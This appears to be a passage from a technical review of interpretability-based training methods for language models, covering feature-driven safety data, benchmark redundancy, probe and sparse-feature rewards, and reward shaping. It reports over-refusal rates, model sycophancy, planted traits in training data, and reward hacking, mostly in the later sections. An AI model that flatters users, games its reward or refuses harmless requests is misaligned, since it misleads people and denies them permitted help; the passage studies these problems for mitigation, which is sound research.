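The resulting data covered 99.74% of the target features, far more than the same number of natural or randomly generated safety examples. The last step nearly guarantees a high figure because it keeps only examples that cover their targets. The figure does show that the language model could write a suitable example for almost every target.

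In the more informative test, the team fine-tuned the model on 50,000 general instructions plus different safety data, then measured how often it complied with harmful requests (attack success) and refused harmless ones (wrongful refusals). Safety accuracy is 100 minus the average of these two error rates.

| Safety data | Attack success (%) | Wrongful refusals (%) | Safety accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
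| None | 73.0 | 3.5 | 61.75 |
| 8,000 natural | 22.0 | 34.5 | 71.75 |
| 4,000 natural, 4,000 random synthetic | 20.0 | 36.0 | 72.00 |
| 4,000 natural, 4,000 feature-driven | 24.0 | 20.5 | 77.75 |
| 120,000 natural | 21.0 | 21.5 | 78.75 |

At the same budget, training on the feature-driven data gave almost six points higher accuracy than training on natural or random synthetic data, and close to the accuracy from 120,000 natural examples. But the whole gain came from fewer wrongful refusals, and the model answered slightly more harmful requests than with either alternative. If harmful and harmless requests were equally common, the random synthetic data would be better for a developer who considered a harmful answer more than about four times as bad as a wrongful refusal.

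Every error rate is a multiple of half a percentage point, which is consistent with 200 test requests of each kind. If the team used that many, attack success differs by only four to eight requests, which could be chance, while wrongful refusals differ by about 30. The wrongful refusal rate also varied a lot with the amount of natural data, rising to 43.0% with 40,000 examples before falling to 21.5% with 120,000. Repeating the training runs would show how much of the gain is reliable.

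### Redundant tests

Feature coverage can also show when a benchmark tests the same thing many times. If a team only needs to know which of several models is best during development, a fraction of the questions may be enough. The Qwen team first measured redundancy directly by ranking models on random subsets of a benchmark, comparing each ranking with the one from the full benchmark, and averaging the agreement over all subset sizes. A benchmark is redundant if small subsets give nearly the same ranking as the full set.

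This requires running every model on every question, so the team looked for a substitute that needs only one model and its SAE. They record which features fire at the last token of each question. If $c_n$ is the average share of the benchmark's features that $n$ random questions cover, and the benchmark has $N$ questions, then its feature redundancy is

$$\hat{R}(D) = \frac{1}{|F(D)|}\sum_{n=1}^{N} c_n$$

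If all three questions in a benchmark activate the same two features, one question is enough to cover both, so the sum is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 and the redundancy is 3/2 = 1.5. If each question instead activates two features that the others don't, the sum is 1/3 + 2/3 + 1 = 2 and the redundancy is 2/6, or about 0.33.

Across 17 benchmarks, this measure had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with the model-based one, which the team calculated from 26 pretraining checkpoints. GSM8K, a set of school math problems, was more redundant than MMLU-Redux, a general knowledge test with more than twice as many questions. Benchmark size may explain part of the correlation, because larger benchmarks tend to score higher on both measures. Using the number of questions alone as a baseline would show how much the features add.

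To compare two benchmarks, the team calculates the share of one benchmark's features that also fire on the other:

$$\mathrm{overlap}(D_1, D_2) = \frac{|F(D_1) \cap F(D_2)|}{|F(D_1)|}$$

Of the features that fire on GSM8K, 63% also fire on the competition problems in MATH. Only 10% of MATH's features fire on GSM8K, which implies that MATH activates about six times as many features. The team concludes that a set of tests containing MATH can drop GSM8K with little loss. The overlap is weak support for this, since 37% of GSM8K's features never fire on MATH.

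The team also checked whether benchmarks with similar features give models similar scores, and found a correlation of 0.68 across 28 pairs of benchmarks. Models that train for longer improve on most tests at once, so the team then adjusted for general ability, and the correlation rose to 0.76. The pairs come from only eight benchmarks, so they provide less evidence than 28 independent comparisons would.

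### Gaps in benchmarks

In *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2025) compare tests with the SAE's whole dictionary to find what all the tests miss, which comparing the tests with each other can't reveal. They ran ten benchmarks on factual knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and bias through Llama 3.1 8B and found 314 features, about 1%, that were effectively absent from all of them. The labels included "The assistant explaining why it needs more information" and "Regulatory classification and compliance requirements".

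Some of the gaps are easy to verify. In a separate analysis with Qwen3-4B, compilation and computer security were among the least represented concepts in SWE-Bench, which tests models on fixing bugs in real software. None of the benchmark's twelve projects is a compiler or a security tool.

However, a missing feature is often not a flaw in the test. Depending on the benchmark, a judge model classified only 4.9% to 34.5% of the Llama features as relevant. The researchers used a language model to identify the missing features that a benchmark should include. For example, it found that a test of social reasoning did not cover instructions about how someone should behave.

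The same method can find concepts on which the model does badly. For each feature, it averages the model's scores on the questions, weighting each score by how strongly the feature fires on that question. If a feature fires with strength 3 on a question the model gets wrong and strength 1 on a question it gets right, the feature's score is 1/4. Features for palindromes, cooking times and politely rejecting requests had some of the lowest scores.

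Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge that a concept can score badly just because it appears in the hardest questions. Treating these scores as measures of ability is also a problem. A low score for a polite-rejection feature means that the model did badly on questions where the feature fired. Most of the benchmarks don't test refusals, so the score is weak evidence of how well the model refuses.

### Shared features and shared abilities

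A feature responds to what a text contains, and much of that may be irrelevant to answering the question, though *Qwen-Scope* describes features as "micro-capabilities". A football feature could fire on both a history question and an arithmetic problem even if they test different skills. This could happen in practice, since a feature for English Premier League football was among the ten with the highest coverage in Bohacek's benchmarks.

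Two problems that require the same calculation can also activate different features. The Qwen team give the example of one problem asking what percentage of spools of thread are blue and another asking what percentage of socks are red. How much their features overlap depends on whether the SAE separates the calculation from the objects. Ma and colleagues found that apparent reasoning features often respond to stock phrases, so two mathematics benchmarks might overlap only because their wording is similar.

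Training results give some evidence on whether covering a feature teaches an ability. When Li and colleagues tried their method on harder reasoning tasks, accuracy on GSM8K rose by only 0.3 to 1.5 points across three models, and scores on a coding benchmark rose by 0 to 1.5 points. They suggest that features from a single layer can't capture reasoning that depends on many layers. The much larger gain on toxicity fits this explanation, because recognising a kind of content is closer to what one feature can represent.

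Coverage also depends on which SAE supplies the features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites earlier findings that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points learn substantially different features. In one set of SAEs examined in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026), only about 20% of the features in one SAE had a closely matching direction in another, although the share rose with more training. A feature missing from a dataset according to one SAE may have no counterpart in another, so coverage percentages from different SAEs aren't directly comparable.

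The practical results may vary less between SAEs than the individual features do. Increasing the dictionary from about 16,000 to 131,000 features raised Li's toxicity score only from 59.7 to 62.7. Bohacek's team found similar themes when they repeated their analysis with an SAE for a different model, though the concepts didn't match one to one.

To test directly whether two benchmarks measure the same ability, a developer could suppress the features they share and see whether scores fall on both. As a control, the developer would suppress the same number of unshared features. Without such a test, a developer can use overlap to find benchmarks that may duplicate each other, but should compare how they rank models before dropping one.

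## Features as the reward

A single reinforcement learning run can use millions of scored responses. A program can score mathematics or code almost instantly, but a person or a language model with web search has to look up each claim in a biography to score its accuracy. Prasad and colleagues at Goodfire instead compute the score from a model's own activations.

A judge with search access labels a large sample once, a probe learns to predict the judge's verdicts from activations, and the probe then scores replies during training. This can work only if the activations already carry information about whether a claim is true. The probe should also be well calibrated, so that about 80% of the replies it scores at 0.8 are good.

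Prasad and colleagues offer three possible reasons why a model would write a false claim that its own activations mark as doubtful. The model also learned to write fiction, so it may not reliably recognise that the task calls for facts. Earlier post-training may have rewarded fluent, confident answers. Or the parts of the network that check a fact may have little influence on the parts that state it. These are guesses, but whichever is right, a probe can't penalise a confident error that produces the same activations as a correct answer.

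### How RLFR works

The method, reinforcement learning from feature rewards (RLFR), trains Gemma 3 12B. Despite the name, it uses no SAE. All its readers are dense probes with attention, which can combine information from many tokens. In the simplest version, with one attention head and two possible verdicts, the probe computes

$$p = \sigma\Big(w \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t v_t + b\Big), \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{e^{q \cdot k_t}}{\sum_s e^{q \cdot k_s}}$$

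Here $k_t$ and $v_t$ are learned linear functions of the activation at token $t$, and $q$ is a learned vector that determines which tokens get the most weight. The year in a false date can therefore get more weight than the words around it.

To get labels, the team had Gemma write long factual answers to about 21,000 prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted about 5 million claims and checked them with web search. It found 65% supported and 23% unsupported, and left the rest undecided. Gemma then had a chance to respond to each unsupported claim, and Gemini graded its corrections and retractions. Gemma succeeded in 15% of its attempted corrections and 69% of its retractions. A retraction only has to identify the doubtful claim and withdraw it.

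Four probes learned from these labels. Each training step uses them as follows:

1. The model in training writes answers, and a frozen copy of the original Gemma processes the text. A localisation probe reads the copy's activations and marks which tokens belong to the same claim.
2. A classification probe estimates the probability that each claim is false. Claims that score at least 0.7 go to the next step.
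3. In a separate context, the model in training sees the flagged claim and chooses to maintain, retract or correct it. It writes 32 replies for each claim.
4. The original Gemma, acting as an ordinary text judge, rejects replies that are unreadable or vague. A correction probe or a retraction probe scores the rest, again from the frozen copy's activations.
5. The update makes replies that scored above the average for their claim more likely, and the others less likely.

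Suppose four replies to one false claim score 0.90 for a good correction, 0.40 for a retraction, 0.30 for a poor correction and 0 for maintaining the claim. The average is 0.40, so the update encourages the good correction, which scored 0.50 above average, and discourages maintaining the claim, which scored 0.40 below.

The scores come from a frozen copy of the model, so the model being trained can raise its reward only by changing its text, not by changing its activations directly. The reward probes ranked replies about as well on the trained model's activations as on the frozen copy's. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites a similar result for other probes whose scores were used in training without passing gradients through the probes.

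Retractions are easier than corrections, so the team capped their reward at 0.65 and subtracted a penalty $\lambda$ that adjusts at every step:

$$\lambda_{n+1} = \lambda_n + 0.2\,(\hat{r}_n - 0.4)$$

where $\hat{r}_n$ is the share of retractions among the usable corrections and retractions. If retractions exceed 40%, the penalty rises. The results at different checkpoints suggest why this was necessary. After 60 steps, the model successfully retracted about half of the false claims the monitor caught and corrected under 3%. By step 360, it retracted 36% and corrected 17%.

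### Where the 58% comes from

On 999 test prompts, Prasad and colleagues report 58% fewer hallucinations than with the original model. This figure describes the whole system, including the monitor and the text it inserts. When the monitor flags a claim, the model writes 32 replies, takes the most common choice of action, and uses the reply with that action that the probe scores highest. The average counts per answer show how much each part contributes:

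| Stage | False claims per answer | Contribution to the 58% |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | |
| Trained model alone | 15.8 | 10 points |
| With corrections and retractions placed in the text | 9.6 | 35 points |
| After subtracting false claims resolved, net of true claims damaged | 7.4 | 13 points |

The largest part of the reduction comes from what the model writes after an insertion. Once its answer contains "actually, let me check that", the model makes fewer false claims in the rest of the answer. A developer who deployed the trained model without the monitor would get only the 10% reduction.

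The inserted text follows the false claim without deleting it, so a reader still sees the error before the correction. A claim that the model successfully retracts counts as resolved.

In this setting, the monitor had a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.56. Out of 100 false claims, it would flag 56 and miss 44. The model would correct about 12 of the flagged claims, retract 20 and mishandle 24.

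False alarms do more damage after training. The monitor wrongly flagged about one true claim per answer. The original model maintained nearly 40% of these claims, but the trained model almost never did. The reward probably caused this, because maintaining a claim always scores 0, even when the claim is true. Rewarding the model for maintaining true claims might fix the problem, but would require another probe or a reliable way to tell when the monitor was wrong.

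Some replies to real errors also overcorrect. In an answer about the US Supreme Court case *Eisner v. Macomber*, the model invented a businessman and a company, then, when correcting itself, wrongly doubted that the case existed. In about 3% of answers, a mistaken reply of this kind derailed the rest of the text.

The fairest baseline is the untrained model with the same monitor and insertions. With only one reply per claim, this setup reduced hallucinations by about 31%. The reported counts imply a reduction of about 57% for the trained model when it is also limited to one reply, so training adds about 25 points when the monitor is present. Supervised fine-tuning on the labelled replies reduced hallucinations by 39% in a single run, but it did not reduce the number of false claims the model made on its own. These results are good evidence that the reinforcement learning contributed something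 beyond the monitor and the training data.

Off-target effects were small. The trained model made as many claims per answer as the original, and Gemini preferred its answers 50.9% of the time. Most benchmark scores moved by about a point or less, although general knowledge, measured by MMLU, fell from 69.2 to 67.2. Placing corrections in the text reduced the number of claims by about 7%, however, so a little of the improvement may come from making fewer claims.

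Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied the labels for the probes, evaluated the final system and judged which answers were better. If Gemini makes a systematic error, the probes can learn it, the reward can reinforce it, and the evaluation can count it as a success. The researchers checked more than 500 examples by hand but don't report a rate of agreement. Some of the grades are debatable. In one answer about cardiac arrest, the model being graded invented a crash on a named motorway as an example of severe blood loss, then replaced it with a general statement about what causes blood loss. Gemini graded this as a correction. A test with human fact-checkers, or at least a different grader, would make the 58% figure more convincing.

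### What the cheaper reward costs

Prasad and colleagues estimate that the probe-based reward cost $3,818 over the first 300 steps, compared with $344,064 for Gemini with search. The second figure assumes one paid search for each reply:

$$32{,}768\ \text{replies per step} \times 300\ \text{steps} \times \$0.035 = \$344{,}064$$

The search-equipped judge could have scored about three steps for the price of the probe-based reward. The estimate for Gemini includes only the search fee, so the real cost would be higher. In an online summary, Prasad and colleagues give a lower figure for their own method, about $2,500 for the whole training run, but don't explain the difference.

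The comparison also leaves out the cost of the labels. The team had Gemini check every claim twice, in batches of ten, and grade about 660,000 replies. At the same price, with one search per request, this would cost roughly $58,000. Even with this included, the probes would be more than five times cheaper for a first run, and later runs could reuse them. But the judge might be cheaper for a developer who needs only a short run.

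The original Gemma could grade replies without the search fee, but this worked badly. When the researchers used the probes to choose the best of 256 replies from the untrained model, the share of caught claims it resolved rose from 17% to 34%. Choosing by Gemma's own ratings raised it only to 22%. In an earlier version of the project, a model trained on Gemma's ratings hallucinated *more*.

Prasad and colleagues conclude that Gemma represents which replies are better but can't express this when prompted. Their comparison of probes with a text judge doesn't quite establish that, because the probes were trained on hundreds of thousands of Gemini's grades, while the judge had only a prompt. Fine-tuning Gemma as a judge on the same grades would separate the benefit of reading activations from the benefit of training on the grades.

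### A reward model that scores through an SAE

In RLFR, a developer can see that a reply scored 0.9 but not why. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with SARM, a conventional reward model whose score is computed only from sparse features.

They first train an SAE on a middle layer of Llama 3, using only the last token of each sentence so that the features describe whole sentences more than single words. They then discard the layers above it and attach a single weight to each feature. For a prompt $x$ and response $y$, the reward is

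$$r(x,y) = \sum_i w_i z_i$$

where $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ at the last token of the response. The model learns from about 80,000 preference pairs by minimising $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, which falls as the chosen response scores further above the rejected one. The SAE's encoder stays fixed, but the weights $w_i$ and the layers below the SAE change.

Two of the learned weights are +0.00071 for a feature labelled "ethical considerations" and −0.00088 for one labelled "harmful actions and advice". If these features fired on a response with strengths of 200 and 50 (numbers invented for this example), they would contribute 0.142 − 0.044 = 0.098 to its reward. A developer who wants to penalise harmful advice more heavily could double the second weight, which would lower the total to 0.054. Responses that don't activate the harmful-advice feature would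 keep the same score.

Zhang and colleagues tried such an edit by multiplying the weight of the feature most associated with safe responses. Scores for the preferred responses to safety prompts rose, and the distribution of all other scores barely changed. But those other scores covered both bad responses to safety prompts and everything unrelated to safety, so the overall distribution could hide a change in a small part of them. A feature for refusals might also fire on refusals of harmless requests, and raising its weight would reward those too. Zhang and colleagues didn't train a language model on the edited reward, so the effect on behaviour is unknown.

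On RewardBench 2, the largest version did slightly better than much bigger models:

| Reward model | Overall score |
|---|---|
| SARM, from the lower half of Llama 3 8B | 73.6 |
| Same, with an SAE trained on all tokens | 71.5 |
| Same, with a randomly initialised encoder | 68.4 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B, a conventional reward model | 71.8 |
| GPT-4.1 as a judge | 72.3 |
| SARM, smaller versions | 62.5 and 64.2 |

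The results show that a reward model can score well even when everything passes through sparse features, but they are weaker evidence that the features improve it. Most of SARM's lead over Skywork-Llama-8B comes from one category, questions with several equally good answers, and SARM does worse on safety and factual accuracy. The comparison with a random encoder shows that the SAE's training matters, but a more natural control would be the same half of Llama with an ordinary dense output, trained on the same pairs.

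Feature labels can also mislead. Texts that activate the "ethical considerations" feature include the stock ending "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." SARM reads only the last token of a response, so a language model trained on this reward might learn to end with a polite offer of help, whatever came before. The design lets a developer find this problem by reading the examples and reduce the feature's weight before training. Zhang and colleagues also show features for compliments, profanity and getting around restrictions, which a developer could inspect in the same way.

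### A reward model that uses only the directions

Training SARM still changes billions of weights. *SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) leaves the language model unchanged and trains only a network with about 130,000 weights, compared with 39 to 108 million for the baseline reward models.

They rank SAE features by how much more often they fire on preferred responses than on rejected ones, and keep the top 128 in each direction. Then they set aside the feature strengths and compute the dot product of the original dense activation $h$ with each feature's direction:

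$$v = \big(h \cdot d_1,\ h \cdot d_2,\ \ldots,\ h \cdot d_{256}\big)$$

The small network turns these 256 numbers into a score. SparseRM therefore mixes the two methods. Its directions come from the SAE, but its values are dense, because an activation nearly always has some component along every direction, even those of features the SAE sets to zero.

That choice made a difference. With 1,000 labelled examples for training on the safety tasks, these were the accuracies of different inputs for Gemma 2 9B:

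| Input to the small network | SafeRLHF (safety) | Red-Teaming (adversarial prompts) | TruthfulQA (truthfulness) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE feature strengths | 92.4 | 88.4 | 91.4 |
| Dot products with random directions | 93.0 | 88.0 | 90.7 |
| Dot products with selected SAE directions | 94.4 | 90.2 | 93.6 |
| Full dense activation | 94.7 | 90.3 | 93.6 |

The SAE's own feature strengths were no better overall than random directions. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the small number of selected features active on any one response. The SAE was still useful for choosing directions, but the full dense activation was equally or slightly more accurate.

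The order changed when Liu and colleagues used the reward models to filter training data, with SparseRM now ahead of the dense version. In each of five rounds, Gemma wrote new pairs of good and bad responses, the reward model removed pairs in which it scored the bad response higher, and DPO trained Gemma on the rest. Final scores on the three tasks were 79.9, 60.4 and 65.2 with SparseRM; 78.7, 59.5 and 64.9 with the dense version; and 78.1, 58.9 and 62.0 without a filter.

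Liu and colleagues argue that the sparse directions transfer better from labelled examples to text the model writes itself. That would be an important advantage, but Smith and colleagues found the opposite for harmful intent. On the two safety tasks, the sparse and dense versions differ by only 12 and 9 of 1,000 test pairs, so another run could reverse the order. Also, the safety scores measure whether the trained model gives the better response a higher probability, not whether it writes safe responses.

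SparseRM is harder to adjust by hand than SARM. Its small network mixes all 256 numbers to produce a score, so no single weight controls how much a feature affects the score. A developer could remove a suspicious direction but would then have to retrain the network.

### Sparse features or a raw direction on GSM8K

Neither of these projects used sparse features to score responses during reinforcement learning. An independent experiment did, and compared them with a dense direction. *Qwen3.5-4B TopK SAE · Layer 18*, the documentation for a publicly released SAE, describes how its developer looked for features whose average strength differed between correct and wrong answers on GSM8K. The reward added ten "helpful" features and subtracted ten "harmful" ones:

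$$R = R_{\text{correct}} + 0.1\,\Big(\sum_{i \in \text{helpful}} z_i - \sum_{j \in \text{harmful}} z_j\Big)$$

where $R_{\text{correct}}$ depends only on whether the final answer is right and each $z$ is an average over the response. Before training, the feature score had a rank correlation of 0.54 with correctness on 100 new questions. A dense direction, the difference between the average activations on correct and wrong answers, did nearly as well at 0.51. Steering with features found in this way had lowered accuracy by 6 to 8 points, so the developer tried using them as a reward instead.

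Each run lasted 100 steps on 500 training questions. The same 100 test questions served for all three:

| Reward | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer only | 64% | 74% |
| Correct answer plus SAE features | 64% | 76% |
| Correct answer plus dense direction | 64% | 65% |

The developer concludes that splitting activations into sparse features removes irrelevant information, such as difficulty, length and style, that made the dense direction harmful as a reward. This is plausible, but the experiment can't establish it. The SAE features beat the plain reward by two questions, which is as much as the plain reward's accuracy fell between steps 80 and 100. The 11-question gap between the features and the dense direction is more interesting, but treating the two scores as independent samples gives a 95% interval of about −2 to 24 points. That interval accounts only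 for the choice of test questions. Each reward was trained with only one random seed, so it is unknown how much the results would vary if the training were repeated.

The two signals differed in more than sparsity. The features came from layer 18 and the dense direction from layer 13. The feature score is a difference between sums of strengths, while the dense score is a cosine similarity, which lies between −1 and 1, so the same multiplier of 0.1 may not give them equal influence. A fairer comparison would read both signals from the same layer, match the size of their rewards, and repeat each run with several seeds.

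Some of the improvement may come from learning how to respond to the prompt rather than from better mathematics. The 64% score came from a bare question-and-answer prompt, whereas the same model scores 88–89% on GSM8K questions in its normal chat format.

Using features chosen by contrasting good and bad answers as a reward can also reinforce the wrong traits. Nagilla and colleagues found that high-reward responses were longer and more often complete. If the features linked to good answers partly track length or a tidy ending, reinforcement learning will strengthen those traits along with correct reasoning.

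A larger run gave the feature reward at every token instead of once per response, which gives the model more information about which parts of an answer to change. Accuracy rose from 64% to 83% on 500 test questions. But the training set was also 15 times larger, and no matching run used the plain reward, so the features may account for little of the gain. On 50 prompts designed to provoke reward hacking, hacked responses rose from two to four, too few to show whether the reward made hacking more common. *SAEPO* (2026) also uses SAE features to assign credit to individual tokens during reinforcement learning.

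## Changing the training signal with features

A developer who finds an unwanted concept in a preference dataset may still want to train on everything else in it. Bhalla and colleagues treat the reward as a sum of many qualities, from which the developer wants to subtract one. They use this idea to connect several techniques that look unrelated, including some that change the data or the prompt instead of the reward.

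### Cancelling a concept

The standard objective for reinforcement learning is the average reward minus a KL penalty with weight $\beta$. For a single prompt, training looks for the probabilities $\pi(y)$ that maximise

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\Big[r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\Big]$$

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one response to another can't help, so $r(y) - \beta \log\big(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)$ must be the same for every response. Rearranging gives

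$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The best policy is therefore the starting policy with each response reweighted by $\exp(r/\beta)$. Let $c(x,y)$ measure how strongly a response expresses the unwanted concept, such as the strength of a sparse feature or the output of a dense probe. Replacing $r$ with $r - \lambda c$ multiplies each weight by $\exp(-\lambda c/\beta)$. If the original reward contained a bonus of $\lambda c$ for the concept, the subtraction cancels it, and expressing the concept no longer adds to the reward.

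Suppose a model is equally likely to give two answers, with $\beta = \lambda = 1$. The sycophantic answer has a reward of 2 and a sycophancy score of 1.5, while the candid one has a reward of 1 and a score of 0. Training on the original reward makes the odds $e^{2-1}$, or about 2.7 to 1 in favour of the sycophantic answer. Subtracting the sycophancy score lowers that answer's reward to 0.5, and the odds become $e^{0.5-1}$, or about 0.6 to 1.

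The formula assumes that the concepts in a reward contribute independently. If a warm tone raises both the sycophancy score and the real value of an answer, the subtraction penalises both. The formula also includes the starting policy, so cancelling the bonus for a trait leaves the trait about as common as it was in that policy.

DPO has no separate reward to edit, but the same correction fits inside its loss:

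$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[s(y_w) - s(y_l)] + \lambda\,[c(y_w) - c(y_l)]\big)\big]$$

Here $s$ is the same measure as in the ordinary DPO loss. If the chosen response scores 1.5 higher on sycophancy than the rejected one and $\lambda = 1$, the pair counts as already partly learned, so its influence on the weights at the start of training falls from $\sigma(0) = 0.5$ to $\sigma(-1.5) \approx 0.18$. A negative $\lambda$ has the opposite effect, and the model learns more of the concept than it would from the data alone.

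### Four places to intervene

Editing the reward in this way is called reward shaping. Bhalla and colleagues compare it with three other ways to stop a model from learning a concept:

| Intervention | What changes during training | Why the model learns less of the concept |
|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | The reward or loss | Expressing the concept earns nothing extra |
| Data filtering | The dataset | Fewer examples or tokens reward the concept |
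| Steering | The activations | The added direction already produces the concept |
| Inoculation prompting | The prompt | The instruction already accounts for the concept |

In the last two, the developer deliberately brings out the unwanted trait during training, which seems backwards. With inoculation prompting, the developer might include an instruction to flatter the user in the training prompt. This makes flattering responses more likely, so the model can fit those in the training data without becoming more flattering in general. The developer drops the instruction when the model is deployed. Steering works the same way, with a vector in place of the instruction.

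As a first test, the team planted traits in Llama 3.1 8B, including formality, overconfidence and a habit of working the word "goblin" into explanations. They rewrote about 5% of the SFT responses to show the trait and replaced about 5% of the preference pairs with pairs in which the chosen response showed the trait and the rejected one was neutral. All four interventions substantially reduced the traits, though filtering individual tokens was less reliable for traits spread across a whole response than for the goblin habit, which was easier to filter because it consists of particular words.

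This test used dense vectors, not SAE features, to detect and steer the traits. The conditions were also favourable, because the pairs were built around a single known trait and the same language model, GPT-4.1-mini, wrote both the poisoned responses and the examples used to derive the vectors.

### Sparse features on formatting

Formatting is a harder test because the habit comes from ordinary training data, along with several similar habits. DPO on Dolci made Llama 3.1 8B use more bold text, emoji, tables, horizontal rules and em dashes. In each run, Bhalla and colleagues targeted one of the five and counted all five by text search. They reported recovery, where 0% is the rate after ordinary DPO and 100% is the rate before DPO.

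The experiments compared several tools for recognising or steering each style: dense directions, linear probes, probes with attention, and one SAE feature per style from the public Llama-Scope suite. Reward shaping and token filtering gave the strongest and most consistent recovery with little loss of benchmark accuracy, but results depended heavily on the tool. The dense tools already differed widely in how well they recognised a style. On held-out examples, the dense direction for em dashes had a token-level F1 score of 0.41, while the attention probe scored 1.00.

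Nearly every method also changed styles it wasn't aimed at. A linear probe for one style behaved more like a probe for formatting in general, even though its negative examples included text in one of the other styles. The sparse features had fewer off-target effects but reduced formatting less.

Bhalla and colleagues attribute both results to feature splitting. For instance, an SAE may have separate features for bold text in different markup languages. Using only one of them leaves emoji alone but also misses much of the bold text. This explanation is plausible, but a weaker intervention would probably have smaller side effects anyway. Comparing interventions at equal recovery of the targeted style would show whether the smaller side effects come from precision or just from weakness. Using all the features for a style might improve recovery without losing precision.

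### Refusals on larger models

To counter the drop in refusals after DPO, the team used dense directions throughout. For each model, they took the difference between the pre-DPO version's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. They scored every response in the dataset along this direction once, before training, so the model could not change the scores as it learned.

The table shows the best reported setting for each method. Each cell gives the average rate of harmful responses on safety tests, followed by the share of harmless requests the model answered, both in per cent.

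| Model | Before DPO | Ordinary DPO | Filtering | Steering | Reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7 / 88.8 | 21.7 / 98.8 | 15.6 / 96.0 | 5.9 / 82.0 | 4.0 / 84.4 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 12.0 / 89.6 | 13.2 / 98.0 | 5.8 / 93.2 | 9.4 / 91.6 | 1.4 / 80.4 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 9.0 / 90.0 | 14.3 / 100 | 5.1 / 97.6 | 11.6 / 99.6 | 3.4 / 96.4 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 7.4 / 88.4 | 19.7 / 97.6 | 5.0 / 94.0 | 17.9 / 98.4 | 0.3 / 85.6 |

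Reward shaping cut harmful responses the most in every model and kept benchmark accuracy within about a point of ordinary DPO. Filtering can only remove pairs that favour compliance, while a negative $\lambda$ also strengthens the training signal from pairs that favour refusal. The developer can adjust $\lambda$ to make the model more or less cautious.

Bhalla and colleagues favour reward shaping for this reason, but the results in the table also give good support for filtering. After DPO with reward shaping, three of the four models answered fewer harmless requests than they did before DPO. Filtering out the 5% of pairs with the strongest preference for compliance over refusal improved all four models on both measures compared with before DPO, though Llama barely improved on harmful responses. A developer who cares about needless refusals might well choose filtering.

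Steering was less dependable. The team first steered away from refusal on chosen responses that refused, so that the model would have to learn a stronger refusal to compensate, but this also weakened the refusal direction. The team got better results by steering on rejected responses instead, to account for the data's bias against refusing. In the 70B model, this reduced harmful responses to 8.8% while the model still answered 98.8% of harmless requests. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement, and the team dropped it from these experiments.

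### Sycophancy and other narrow habits

The interventions did much worse on the narrow behaviours that the audit of Dolci had uncovered. The team tested each behaviour with 100 prompts. The physics prompts contained fake notation and nonsense equations, and a judge used a 1-to-7 scale to rate how much the model praised the question.

| Behaviour | Before DPO | Ordinary DPO | Best intervention | Share of the increase undone |
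|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise for nonsense physics | 1.32 | 2.18 | 1.80 | 44% |
| Invented links on sensitive subjects | 37 | 412 | 354 | 15% |
| Naming the benchmark behind a question | 8% | 25% | 23% | 12% |
| Taboo fan fiction (content score) | 3.26 | 3.87 | 3.83 | 7% |

Only the reduction in links was statistically reliable, and it came from using a text search to remove 9,732 pairs with links in the chosen response. Reward shaping with a dense direction barely changed the number of links, but it produced the improvement on physics at the highest weight tried. For benchmark knowledge, the team applied a fixed correction to pairs selected by clusters of SAE features. Removing the prompt cluster left the model slightly better at naming benchmarks, at 28%.

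On a set of 15 tests, general sycophancy hardly changed. Increasing $\lambda$ only brought it back to roughly its level before DPO, which was already high. Very large values of $\lambda$ lowered benchmark accuracy without making the model any less sycophantic. There were so few clearly sycophantic pairs outside the physics cluster that changing the weight on the correction could have little effect. A developer with this problem probably needs new pairs that contrast sycophantic answers with candid ones, or a change to the earlier SFT data.

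Adding a trait was easier. When reward shaping favoured a dense direction for playfulness, the model became steadily more playful as the shaping weight increased, but its benchmark accuracy fell roughly in proportion.

### Persona vectors and concept ablation

The playfulness direction follows the persona-vector method of Chen, Arditi and colleagues. A persona vector is the difference between a model's average activations when it shows a trait and when it doesn't, so it is dense and needs no SAE. In preventative steering, the developer adds the vector for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) notes that Chen, Arditi and colleagues favoured this method because it preserved capabilities, but didn't test whether models still refused harmful requests. The refusal results above are a good reason to run that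 test.

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) takes the concept away during training instead of supplying it. For a single direction $d$ of length 1, it replaces each activation $h$ with

$$h' = h - (h \cdot d)\,d$$

Nothing remains along $d$, so the model can't lower its training loss by using the concept there. This removes the training incentive to strengthen it. The developer lifts the restriction once training ends. CAFT can use SAE features to define what it removes, but the calculation works equally well with dense directions.

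*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods in nine setups, each with one trait to learn and one to avoid. In one setup, Qwen2.5 7B was fine-tuned on reckless advice about extreme sports, translated into French. The model was supposed to learn to answer in French without becoming misaligned in general. On average, inoculation prompting and preventative steering were better than CAFT at balancing learning the wanted trait against avoiding the unwanted one. A KL penalty that kept the model close to its original behaviour on neutral text did worst. The confidence intervals were wide and the ranking of the methods changed from setup to setup, so this is weak evidence against CAFT.

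*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) and concurrent work introduced inoculation prompting, which has since reduced emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75–90% in production reinforcement learning. But it depends on a prompt that can bring out the trait. The comparison by Riché and colleagues included three setups where no prompt could do this reliably, such as hate speech from a model trained to refuse it. Inoculation prompting was among the worst methods in these setups, while preventative steering worked in two of them.

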